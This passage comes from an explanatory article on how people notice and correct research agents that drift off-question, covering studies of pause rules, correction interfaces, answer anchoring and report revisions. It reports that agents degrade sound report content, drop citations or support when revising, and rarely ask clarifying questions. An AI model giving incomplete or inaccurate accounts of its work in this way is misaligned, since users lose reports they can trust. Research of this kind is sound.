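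The two numbers aren't on the same scale, so the advice was not "five times as personal" as the searches. The scoring itself widens the gap. Suppose a run sends ten requests, two of which concern safety for women travelling alone. Its searches score only 0.2 in that direction, but the whole report gets the full score if it contains a single piece of main advice for women and none specifically for men.

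An exploratory part of the study suggests that the searches were less uniform than 0.15 implies. Runs for different users covered the same broad sub-question in 363 of 390 comparisons, but agents divided their requests a little differently for each user. In 41 of 57 sub-questions, this division varied more between users than between repeated runs for one user.

The manager can't conclude from generic queries that the agent has lost track of who is asking, because it may apply the personal details when it writes. Nor does a report that mentions ward nurses throughout show that the agent looked for evidence about them, since it could have read about offices and still addressed its recommendations to nurses. Liu and colleagues measured the direction of the advice, not whether the sources supported it.

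Drafts also come late. In runs where the agent both searched and saved a draft, 84 of 86 first drafts came after the last retrieval, so a person who waits for a draft will usually see it only after the agent has finished searching. The drafts were, however, a good preview of the final advice. When the last saved draft suited the right user and the agent then changed the text, the final advice still suited that user in 39 of 41 cases.

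The study has serious limits. The evaluating model could read only 79.1% of the pairs for searches and 62.7% for final advice, and the averages leave out the rest. If every unreadable pair had shown no contrast, the figure for final advice would fall to roughly 0.52, still well above the figure for searches. For the human check, Liu and colleagues report totals for 312 items per round, but they scaled these up from the proportions in a surviving check of only 13 items. The "192 of 312" on which the two main reviewers agreed is really 8 of 13. They disclose this and say that the larger totals add no independent evidence.

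The tasks were also in Chinese, the agents mostly ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and many runs were short. Most importantly for steering, the fact that mattered was always in the prompt, whereas it was missing from the manager's request.

### Signs a person can check

Several signs of drift are easy to check if the product shows its queries and the pages it has opened, but none is reliable on its own.

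| Sign | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the question disappears from many queries in a row | The agent has found a better term, such as "nurse retention", or is filling in background | The words stay but the meaning changes, as with the housing fund |
| New search words come from off-topic pages | A page about offices can still supply a useful term, such as "intention to leave" | The agent changes the question itself, before it has read anything |
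| Queries and results keep repeating | The agent is double-checking, or has found most of what exists | Moving to a new subject brings in plenty of fresh pages |
| Most of the recently opened pages are about something else | A general report has a chapter on hospitals | The titles fit, but the studies are about the same hours squeezed into four days |
| The draft barely covers part of the question | The evidence doesn't exist, and the agent has looked | The draft discusses nurses throughout but relies on office studies |

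Whether the queries still mention the question's subject is probably the best sign for a busy person to check, because queries are short and ten can be read at a glance. Related words should count, so "ward", "nurse" and "shift" are all hospital terms. Repeated results are a better sign that an agent is stuck than that it has left the question. In the hospital run, results might even repeat less when the agent abandons hospitals for offices.

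Probability can help a manager decide how long to wait before worrying that a search has left the question. Suppose half the queries in a healthy run of 80 concern hospitals in some way, and that these fall at random. The chance of at least one stretch of five queries without a hospital is about 70%, so a manager who reacted to every such stretch would needlessly interrupt most good runs. The chance of a stretch of ten is under 4%. Long gaps are more common in practice because real agents finish one sub-question before starting the next, so it is worth checking the agent's plan before objecting. Waiting for ten queries takes an eighth of the run, or about two and a half minutes out of 20.

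A second AI model could do the counting instead of the manager, and correct the search when it drifts. It could compare the queries with the typed request and detect that they no longer mentioned hospitals, but the request wouldn't show it that studies of clerical staff were the wrong ones.

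## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

Only the manager knows that the worry is about nurses, so the agent has to hear from the manager at some point. A designer can set that point in advance, let the agent choose it, or leave it to the manager to interrupt.

### Who chooses the moment

A fixed checkpoint might come after the plan, or after every 20 searches. The manager knows when to expect it, but it comes whether or not there is anything to decide. In a run with four checkpoints, the manager might catch the office trials at the first and have nothing to decide at the other three.

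If only the manager can interrupt, they can correct mistakes that the agent hasn't detected. Pan and colleagues designed their tool to let people pause a run, add requirements and redirect it without starting again. However, someone has to watch the agent while it works. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports tests of a web-browsing agent in which people spent an average of 24 seconds intervening in each standard task, while the agent worked for 93 seconds. They had to stay ready to intervene throughout, and were neutral on whether the agent had saved them time. Users were happier with a later version that stepped in only when needed.

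If an agent decides when to pause, the manager doesn't have to watch it, but the agent has to recognise when it needs help. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs its system to ask the user only after its other agents have failed. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes pauses triggered by repeated tool failures, stalled progress, ambiguous observations, risky actions or low confidence in a final answer. None of these conditions would stop the hospital run, because the agent can search for office trials without difficulty.

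Agents left to their own judgement often don't ask. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026), two agents compared Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some requests asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, without defining it. The OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability, and whenever it named a stronger company on growth, it chose Microsoft. The Anthropic agent looked at how fast each company was growing and chose Alphabet. One question would have settled which kind of growth the user meant, but neither agent asked it in any of the 36 runs. No user was there to answer, so this is evidence of what the agents do by default, not of what they are able to do. But in *DeskCraft* (2026), a test on desktop software, agents could ask and still rarely did when the goal was unclear.

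### What an interruption costs

*LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the person has to switch attention, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions erode trust. The wait may be the biggest drawback for a research agent. If the person is in a meeting, one question can hold up a 20-minute run for an hour, unless the agent works on other directions while it waits.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded how programmers reacted when an AI assistant approached them unprompted. Of 398 approaches, they engaged with 53.3%, ignored 34.7% and found 12.1% disruptive. They engaged with 73.1% of the approaches that followed a change to several lines of code, but ignored about half of those that came just after they finished a block. Many of those messages only acknowledged the work. The programmers were already at the keyboard, so these figures probably understate how often someone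 who has walked away would miss a question.

The content of a question matters too. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charged an agent for each question as follows:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Reading effort and avoidability each run from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they picked one as more tiring, it was the one with the higher combined score 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choices almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%), which suggests that avoidable questions tire people more than long ones do.

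Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced this burden by only 16% in customer-service tasks, whereas a hard limit of one to three questions reduced it by 36% to 73%. Agents under the limit kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but they would have earned much of that score without asking anything. They kept 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

Limits helped less on research tasks. With a limit of between one and eight questions, the cost fell by 15.6%, but the average score also fell, from 32.7 to 29.6. The simulated user in these tasks held 2 to 20 clues and revealed one per question, so further questions remained useful. Real requests may depend less on collecting clues one at a time, but a research question with many unstated parts could easily need more than three answers.

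### How long a question can wait

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. The table gives the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent got the information | Goal, short tool-use tasks | Data source, short tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
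|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. That holds for the short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, so the information had to arrive within the first action or two to be of much use. In code repair, learning the goal late still helped a lot. A research run is probably somewhere in between, since the manager's agent can abandon its office pages and search again, but only if it has time left.

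The same researchers also let three models decide whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average starting halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are older models, but the delay is a reason to schedule one early pause instead of relying on the agent to ask.

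### Weighing the answer against the interruption

The idea of weighing the benefits of interrupting a person against the drawbacks goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an assistant that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted this help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected value.

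The same method can be applied to the manager's agent, which suspects that the manager wants the office trials dropped. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | Carry on | Ask | Drop the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager wants them dropped | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The manager wants them kept | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the probability is 50%, carrying on is worth 0.6 on average, asking 0.75 and dropping the trials 0.5, so the agent should ask. Asking is the best choice between 33% and 78%. Below 33% the agent should carry on, and above 78% it should drop the trials without asking. If the manager is busy and both values for asking fall by 0.2, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should switch from carrying on to dropping the trials at 56%. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with a long email before the system offered help.

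Deciding between several possible questions takes one more step. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model imagine each possible answer and work out how much better it could then act:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of asking

If one answer would settle the matter, the longer formula gives the same result as the rule for questions before a run, which compares the expected loss from a wrong guess with the burden of asking. The longer formula also covers answers that settle only part of the matter.

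Dong and colleagues compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. But in Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests, an adapted version failed to reduce the burden on users and achieved less for each unit of attention it used. Like the simpler rule, this one fails when the agent is overconfident.

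### How SteER decides

Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, applied a cost-benefit rule to long research runs. Their system, SteER, works like this:

1. It starts from the request and a short description of the user, and infers a checklist of things this user would want covered.
2. It searches, then proposes several directions with a confidence score for each, including a "wild card" from outside the user's apparent interests.
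3. It cuts these to a varied shortlist, which had three directions in the experiments. The first is the one with the highest confidence, and each later one is the least similar to those already on the list.
4. It decides whether to pause. If it does, the user picks directions by number and can add new ones. If it doesn't, it pursues the whole shortlist.
5. It updates its description of the user and the checklist from any reply.
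6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 under each direction, so the directions form a tree. After three levels, it writes the report.

SteER pauses if the expected gain is greater than the cost of pausing. The cost is

*C*₀ × (1 + pauses / tolerance)

where *C*₀ is the base cost of an interruption, from 0 to 1, "pauses" counts earlier pauses within the same top-level direction, and "tolerance" sets how quickly the cost grows with each one. The experiments used a total tolerance of three pauses, divided equally among the top-level directions, which makes one each if there are three.

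The gain comes from directions that SteER expects the user to drop:

gain = sum over dropped directions of (execution cost − utility)

The execution cost is an estimate of the work that would follow if SteER pursued the direction. Utility is the expected improvement in checklist coverage, plus half the score for exploring neglected topics and half the score for finding new information.

Suppose SteER is researching nurse resignations and has shortlisted three directions. The best is shorter shifts. The other two are productivity in office firms, with a utility of 0.2, and the history of the four-day week, with a utility of 0.1. Each of these two would cost 0.6 to pursue, and SteER predicts that the manager would reject both. The gain from asking is (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.9.

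With *C*₀ = 0.7 and a tolerance of one pause, the first pause has a cost of 0.7 × (1 + 0/1) = 0.7, which is less than 0.9, so SteER asks. If it later reaches an identical choice in the same direction, the cost rises to 0.7 × (1 + 1/1) = 1.4, so it continues without asking and pursues all three.

The rule gives no value to new directions the manager might suggest. If the manager would have replied "look at how they cover nights", the gain is still 0.9. If all three directions are reasonable but none mentions nights, SteER expects the manager to drop none of them, so the gain is zero and it doesn't ask, although that is when a suggestion would help most. The conference's plain-language summary of *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research* describes a system that considers how much a person's input could change the research, but the formula counts only the change that comes from dropping directions.

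SteER also has an odd way of predicting which directions the user will drop. It puts a range around each direction's utility, wider when its confidence is lower, and predicts that the user will keep any direction whose range reaches that of the top-scoring one. Suppose the top direction in the example has a utility of 0.9. If SteER's confidence in all three scores is 0.9, it predicts that the manager will drop two directions, so it asks. If its confidence is 0.5, the ranges overlap and it predicts that the manager will keep all three, so it doesn't ask. SteER therefore asks when its confidence is high rather than low, which is nearly the reverse of Horvitz's approach. An agent confident enough to predict the rejections could also drop the two directions itself, without interrupting the manager.

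The execution cost also understates differences in the amount of work. In the experiments' trees, it is 0.5 for a direction with nothing beneath it and 0.93 for one with 12 directions beneath it. (The 0.6 in the example is a round number.) An early pause can save 13 times as much work as a late one, but the formula treats the saving as less than twice as large.

### What SteER gained

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 questions paired with invented users. A language model described each user and listed five to eight aspects the user would want a report to cover. Another model scored each report's alignment by grading every aspect as missing, partly covered or fully covered. It also scored focus, the share of a report's key points that concerned any of the aspects.

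| System | What it knew about the user at the start | Alignment | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteER, *C*₀ = 0.7 | First sentence of the description | 85.70 | 86.45 |
| GPT-Researcher | Full description | 79.48 | 83.83 |
| GPT-Researcher | First sentence | 74.59 | 81.68 |
| GPT-Researcher | Nothing | 66.63 | 78.42 |
| Open Deep Research | Full description | 77.20 | 86.10 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | Full description | 75.72 | 86.02 |

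SteER scored about six points higher than the best baseline on alignment, but about the same as two other baselines on focus. Giving the baseline GPT-Researcher a full description of the user raised its alignment score by nearly 13 points without any pauses, so a person who can describe themselves well at the start may get much of the benefit that way.

The simulated user chose directions using the same aspects that the judging model later scored, as in the tests of clarifying questions before a run. It also answered every question, never tired and never contradicted itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses, because SteER also differs from the baselines in how it builds its tree and describes its user. The table doesn't include a version of SteER that never paused, which would have been useful.

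Changing *C*₀ gives some indication of what the pauses contribute. SteER typically paused about ten times per run when *C*₀ was 0, and fewer than twice when it was 0.8 or above. Alignment generally fell as pauses became rarer, but rose slightly around 0.7, the setting that Ai and colleagues chose for the main comparison. That rise may be chance, and choosing the setting after seeing the scores would slightly inflate the result. The sweep does give good evidence that a simple number can control how often the system interrupts. When a language model decided whether to pause, it stopped far more often than the three times the researchers had budgeted for.

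Human readers also preferred SteER's reports. Twelve graduate students made 58 pairwise comparisons of finished reports and chose SteER's about 86% to 90% of the time for alignment and about 83% for focus. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated its coverage of the user's aspects at 1.45 on average, compared with 0.83 for the baselines. This gap is wider than the one in the judging model's scores, which is reassuring because those scores correlated only moderately with the students' (0.34).

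But the students judged reports for invented users and never steered the agent themselves, so they didn't wait for a question, choose between directions or find out whether the interruptions were worth it. Their instructions also allowed them to scan headings and opening sentences, which would favour a report organised around the checklist. The study is good evidence that SteER's reports fitted the stated aspects, but it didn't test whether real people would enjoy using SteER or steer it well.

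### Whether steering narrows the research

A person who keeps choosing directions may steer the research towards what they already believe. A manager who is keen on the four-day week might choose to look at successful trials, then at why they succeeded, and end up with a well-cited case for a decision they had already made. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The evidence for this is indirect. Sharma and Suchdev cite a study of AI answer engines which found that responses often reinforced a position implied by the question. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises research that links conversational search to selective exposure and greater polarisation, even when the underlying model was meant to be neutral. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that agents responded measurably to information about the user. None of these works tested people choosing directions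 for a research agent.

Leaving the agent alone doesn't guarantee balance either. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how early evidence affects an agent's later queries, the documents it selects and when it stops, so a report can summarise its sources faithfully even though those sources are one-sided. Agents also rarely broaden their searches unprompted. A manager who picked "hospitals that tried a four-day week and gave it up" would make the research less one-sided.

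SteER has three mechanisms to keep the research varied: the shortlist of dissimilar directions, the bonus for neglected topics, and the bonus for new information. Ai and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Alignment | Focus | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.82 | 87.79 | 90.27 | 93.15 |
| No bonus for neglected topics | 84.98 | 85.17 | 89.86 | 92.60 |
| No bonus for new information | 82.81 | 86.40 | 90.41 | 92.73 |
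| No varied shortlist | 84.57 | 84.29 | 88.63 | 91.09 |

Variety didn't reduce alignment in this test. Removing the bonus for new information lowered alignment by three points, probably because the agent spent more time confirming what it had already found and less on the user's other aspects. The varied shortlist increased breadth the most, but only by about two points. Differences of about a point may be noise, since the full system's own focus score was 1.3 points lower in the main comparison than in this test.

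However, a report can be broad without being balanced. Studies of burnout, resignations and night cover would span three topics, but all of them could come from hospitals where the four-day week succeeded. SteER's bonuses reward new topics and unfamiliar text, which may not include evidence against the user's view. SteER scored higher on balance in the main comparison, 84.19 to 82.76, but the ablations left that score out. The simulated users had interests but no opinions to defend, so the experiments couldn't show whether the mechanisms keep a report balanced when the user wants a particular answer.

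The simulated users also had instructions not to choose directions outside their interests, so they would normally have rejected the wild card. The pause rule even encourages this, because a wild card adds little to the checklist and so tends to have low utility, and SteER counts its expected removal as a gain from asking. The protection is therefore weakest when the person is steering. A safer design would always pursue one direction aimed at finding contrary evidence, even if the manager doesn't pick it. That would use some of the run on pages the manager didn't ask for, but the manager could still decide how much weight to give them.

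## Getting the agent to follow a correction during the run

Once the manager has spotted the office trials and decided to interrupt, the correction has to reach the agent without erasing the useful work, and the agent has to follow it through to the final report. Good software solves most of the first problem. The second depends on the model, which can search for the right things after a correction and still answer the old question.

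### What the interface has to provide

The manager needs to see the plan, pause the run, change something and resume from the same point. ResearStudio, an open-source research agent that Yang and Weng (2025), in *ResearStudio*, built around these controls, handles a correction like this:

1. The agent writes its plan into a to-do file that the manager can open at any time.
2. Every search, command and change to a file appears on the page as it happens.
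3. The manager pauses the run. This halts all calls to the language models, so the agent doesn't keep searching while the manager types.
4. The manager edits the file, perhaps deleting "productivity in offices" and adding "night cover". The system saves the new version and notifies the part of the agent that carries out the steps.
5. The manager resumes the run.

The notification in step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the agent may keep working from an older copy of the plan, and the user's edits will have no effect. Users can also reject a search result or ask the agent to follow it further.

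Yang and Weng tested the agent on GAIA, a set of questions with short, checkable answers, and it got about 70% right with nobody intervening. So the controls don't stop it from working well alone. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't show whether people improve its work. They also warn that watching a run continuously is tiring and that spotting subtle errors takes expertise.

Pan and colleagues began work on InterDeepResearch by watching the eight frequent users in their study work with existing products and say aloud when they would step in. The users often had too little information about what the agent was doing. One could see that OpenAI's agent was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for. Others couldn't tell how one step had led to the next.

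The resulting tool shows a run as a log, as a diagram that links each action to the earlier ones it drew on, and as cards with the full text of what the agent found or wrote. If a strange claim about productivity turned up in the agent's notes, the manager could trace it to an office trial and correct the run from there. To intervene, the user presses a stop button and types a message. A "Refer in Chat" button attaches a passage from the run to that message.

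The researchers' demonstration shows why attaching a passage helps. A recruiter looks for Chinese founders among the companies in one intake of Y Combinator, a startup investor. She first tells the agent to stop searching haphazardly and find a complete list of the companies. Later, many pages fail to load because the agent has invented company names. She attaches the original list and tells the agent to follow it in order, making clear which list she means.

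Fifteen frequent users of research agents then tried the tool and rated its support for steering 4.40 out of 5 on average. The study included no comparison system, so participants could compare the tool only with their memories of other products. Their ratings show that they liked the controls, but not that their reports improved. The tool's benchmark scores, like ResearStudio's, come from runs that nobody interrupted. One participant wanted to delete earlier material from the agent's memory, and another wanted to edit it.

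### Which products accept corrections

In their 2025 comparison, Yang and Weng found no way to redirect research during a run in the agents from OpenAI, Google, Kimi or Grok. OpenAI has since added one. Its February release notes, quoted by MacRumors (2026), announced "the ability to adjust direction mid-run". OpenAI says on its help page that users can also change which sources the agent may use while it is working. In later release notes, OpenAI (2026) describes the same kind of steering for deep research in ChatGPT Work. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that adds context to a long-running request without restarting it.

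A product can also make corrections less likely by encouraging people to leave. Kimi's *Deep Research stuck or not returning results* tells users that a run takes 10 to 25 minutes and that they can close the page and wait for a notification that it has finished. This is convenient, but a manager who has left won't catch the office trials during the run.

### Searching for the new question, answering the old one

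Suppose a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the agent finds the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The agent searches for the number and finds the evidence, but still answers "Harlem Globetrotters". *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure answer-target anchoring.

Anchoring is harder to notice than a failed search, because anyone watching the queries would think the correction had worked. The manager's agent could spend half an hour reading about nurses who resign and then open its report with a conclusion about productivity.

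Thakur and colleagues trace the problem to training. Models usually learn to search by practising on questions that never change, so they get no practice in switching. SteerSearch changes the practice:

1. A language model breaks a question into a chain of two to five smaller ones.
2. The agent starts on the first, reasoning and searching as usual.
3. After a random number of turns, the next question arrives. Everything the agent has found so far stays in view.
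4. If the agent gives an answer before the last question has arrived, the software deletes that answer and carries on.
5. Only the answer to the last question earns a reward.

The random timing keeps the agent from learning when to expect interruptions. Of the 40,000 practice questions, 16,000 had no interruptions, so that the agent would still work normally when left alone.

The comparison model, Search-R1, had the same starting point and the same number of practice questions, but none with interruptions. The table gives the share of interrupted questions that each version answered correctly, averaged over four sets of questions:

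| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Uninterrupted questions only (Search-R1) | 11.1% | 36.6% |
| SteerSearch | 31.3% | 44.6% |
| SteerSearch with an added reward | 39.6% | 45.1% |

The added reward compares embeddings of the agent's reasoning with the user's questions:

reward signal = similarity to the questions including the new one − similarity to the questions before it

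The signal is positive when the reasoning has moved towards the new question. The signal helped the weaker model a lot but barely helped the stronger one. On average, neither model lost accuracy on uninterrupted questions.

When Search-R1 received the whole chain of questions at the start, the 3B model scored 16.5% and the 4B model 34.3%, not far from their scores when interrupted. The models seem to have trouble working out which of several questions they should now answer even without an interruption, so interruption itself may not be the main difficulty.

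These are small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, answering short factual questions from Wikipedia. SteerSearch also helped larger versions of Qwen2.5, but its lead shrank from 27.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 8.6 at 14 billion, mainly because Search-R1 improved. The much larger models in commercial agents probably anchor less often. The results still show that training can improve how well a model follows corrections separately from how well it searches.

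In one side experiment, leaving a finished answer to an earlier question in the record during training did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning. The manager should therefore try to correct the agent before it writes down a conclusion.

### Withdrawn instructions that still count

Large models also struggle when a request changes. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a test built from 125 tasks in coding, maths, database queries, summarising and tool use. In one version, the model received the final request in a single message. In the others, a simulated user built up the request over a conversation, replacing some details and withdrawing others. The researchers included a withdrawn instruction only if obeying it would change the grade.

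All eight models did much worse when the request changed over a conversation than when it came in a single message. They got between 58% and 64% of the tasks fully right with a single message, but only between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 59% to 18%. The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. In a control with as many turns but no changes to the request, the average score was 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the matching conversations with changes.

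Obeying withdrawn instructions caused only part of the loss. The models also had to assemble the task from pieces, and they often correctly left out what the user had deleted. In the tool-use tasks, they commonly put a replacement value in the wrong field. The hardest conversations were also far messier than any the manager is likely to produce, averaging about 37 turns in a larger sample.

The proposed remedy, StateForge, keeps a list of current requirements. After each message from the user, a tracking model adds, changes or deletes items. When it deletes a requirement, it also deletes any conclusions that depended on it. If the manager withdrew the office trials, for example, it would also delete the agent's note that "a four-day week raises output". The agent then reads the updated list, followed by the user's latest message.

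| What Qwen3.5-122B had to work from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a rolling summary of older turns | 0.354 |
| The conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation plus a perfectly accurate list | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, in one message | 0.778 |

The summary didn't help, perhaps because it can keep an old value alongside its replacement. The list recovered a quarter of the loss. But even with a perfect list, the model scored far lower than on a clean request, so old instructions seem to do harm just by staying in the context. This supports the request of the participant who wanted to delete earlier material from InterDeepResearch.

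The list may not need a special system. Zhang and colleagues also tried plain recaps with the same computing budget and could not show that StateForge was better. In a separate test with live tools, the agent scored 0.103 lower in partial credit when the final request was not restated, but this loss disappeared when the simulated user restated the whole request near the end. None of these tasks involved web research, but restating a request takes the manager only one sentence.

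### What a correction breaks elsewhere

A correction given after the draft can damage parts of the report that were fine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* with a test called Mr Dre. Five research agents wrote reports on questions that had expert-written checklists. A simulated user then asked the agent to add one missing item, change the format, or just reflect and revise.

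When asked to add a missing item, every agent did so more than 90% of the time. In the same revisions, an average of 31% of the checklist items that the report had already covered got worse or disappeared. Across all three kinds of feedback, the share of items damaged ranged from 16% to 28%, depending on the agent. Four of the five agents ended up with lower coverage than they started with, because a revision that fixed one item could break several others.

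When OpenAI's agent, running on o4-mini, added a missing item to a report, the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points. When Perplexity's agent was told to reflect on its report, it returned a version with no citations 68% of the time. By the fourth version, Perplexity's reports still contained only 66% of all the fixes the user had asked for.

A separate model that only edited the report did less damage. For OpenAI's agent, it cut the share of broken items from 29.6% to 10.7%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. But support for the citations fell even further. Putting several requests into one message also raised coverage and left fewer items broken.

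Feedback on how the agent did its research had better results at first. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, had a language model look for patterns in what a report had covered and missed, and turn them into advice on two or three themes. For a report on deepfake detection, the advice was to read the laws themselves instead of policy overviews, to examine specific detection systems, and to find figures on how they perform in real use. The report's score rose from 50 to 79. Over 50 tasks, the average scores were:

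| Model | First report | After reviewing its own work | After one round of advice | After two rounds | Satisfied criteria lost in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 9.0% |

When the agents reviewed their own work without advice, they searched more, but not for what was missing. One round of advice added 8 to 15 points. A second round helped DeepSeek, barely helped GPT-4.1-mini and made GPT-4.1 worse.

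Much of the damage occurs because the agent software rewrites the whole report every time. In the second round, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited links and under 2% of its five-word sequences, so it had to get nearly everything right again. DeepSeek kept 54% of its links and 27% of its wording, and lost much less.

Good advice also fails when the agent can't find the source. In a task on the finances of CME Group, an exchange operator, the advice was to use quarterly filings. The agent found one missing figure, but it declared another unavailable and got a net income figure wrong after previously getting it right. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

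Both studies tested the same open-source agent with GPT-4.1-mini. Asking it for one missing item lowered coverage by 5 to 12 points, whereas advice on its research raised the score by 15 points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and scoring differ, but the contrast is plausible. Advice such as "use evidence from hospitals, not offices" can improve many parts of a report at once, while a request to "add a paragraph on hospitals" fixes one part and risks damaging the others. Both studies are also circular in the same way as the clarifying-question tests, because the feedback came from the checklist later used to grade the report.

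The manager can avoid most of this damage by stepping in while the agent is still searching, before it has a finished report to break.

### What an AI supervisor can take over

Someone has to notice a problem before correcting it, and a second model could do some of the monitoring. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a model to supervise a search agent. At each step, the supervisor makes a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent's next action is likely to affect the outcome. If so, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences, such as a query to run. The agent receives the note for its next action only. The yes-or-no judgement takes about 0.3 seconds, and producing a note takes about 30 seconds.

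To train the supervisor, the researchers paused runs at various points and had it write four different notes at each point. They let the agent continue with each note and with none, then rewarded the supervisor for the notes that led to better answers.

On seven sets of factual questions, the agent alone scored 42.70 out of 100, based on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. An untrained supervisor raised the score by 1.84 points, while the trained one raised it by 6.66 with an average of 0.93 notes per task. Training the same model to write a plan beforehand added about three points, and training it to check the final answer added about two.

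Like SteerSearch, this experiment used small open models. The supervisor, Qwen3-8B, was stronger than the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, so its notes may have helped partly by passing on better ideas. But training also mattered, since the same supervisor had little effect without it. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor lowered the score by 1.04 points when it stepped in occasionally and by 7.14 when it stepped in at every handover.

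This supervisor receives only the question and the agent's history, but that is enough to catch wasted searches. In one run, the agent ran three more searches on the same film after it had already identified the actress it needed. In the hospital run, the supervisor could also detect the shift to offices, so the manager would not have to watch for it.

The manager would still have to supply what the typed request leaves out, because a supervisor that guessed might push the agent firmly towards the wrong staff. But the manager may have to do this only once, because if the correction were added to the question the supervisor sees, the supervisor could hold the agent to it for the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues did not test this. Their notes disappear after one action, which suits a single instruction such as "run this query next" but not a lasting correction such as "the question is about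 nurses".

### A correction for the hospital run

Suppose the manager pauses the run after query 20. Among the office trials, the agent has opened two useful hospital studies. The manager could write:

> Drop the office trials and productivity, including any conclusions you drew from them. Keep the two hospital studies and the distinction between shorter hours and compressed hours. Put the question you need to answer at the top of the plan: "When hospitals cut ward nurses' hours at the same pay, do fewer nurses resign, and how do the wards cover nights?" Then search for "nurse retention reduced hours".

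This takes a minute or two to write. It removes the old conclusions as well as the old topic, protects the work worth saving, and restates the whole question so that the agent doesn't have to piece it together from two messages. Shorter corrections leave more room for error:

| Correction | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| "Too much about offices" | Search for productivity in hospitals |
| "Add something on nurses" | Write one paragraph about nurses and leave the plan alone |
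| "Look at night shifts too" | Add a topic and keep all the wrong ones |
| "No, start again" | Throw away the two hospital studies and repeat the same misreading |

The manager could also stop the run and start a new one with the corrected question and links to the two studies. After 20 of 80 queries, that wastes about five minutes and less than a dollar, and the new run starts without the old instructions. Given the IntentFlux results, restarting is probably better when nearly everything found so far is irrelevant to the question. If the agent has reached query 60 and found a dozen good studies, correcting the existing run makes more sense.

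Either way, the manager should check the answer as well as the searches. The report's first paragraph should state whether nurses stay. If it is about productivity instead, the agent read different sources after the correction but still answered the same question as before.

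## Working with the little feedback people give

The manager's correction required someone who was still watching at query 20 and willing to type for a minute or two. Search engine logs from the 1990s suggest that few people will do this, because very few users gave feedback even when it took a single click.

### "More Like This"

Excite, a popular web search engine in the late 1990s, offered relevance feedback through a "More Like This" link beside each result. Someone who searched for "recipes" and liked a site on cookie recipes could click the link to look for similar sites. Spink, Jansen and Ozmultu (2000) studied 51,473 queries that 18,113 people sent on 9 March 1997, in *Use of query reformulation and relevance feedback by Excite users*.

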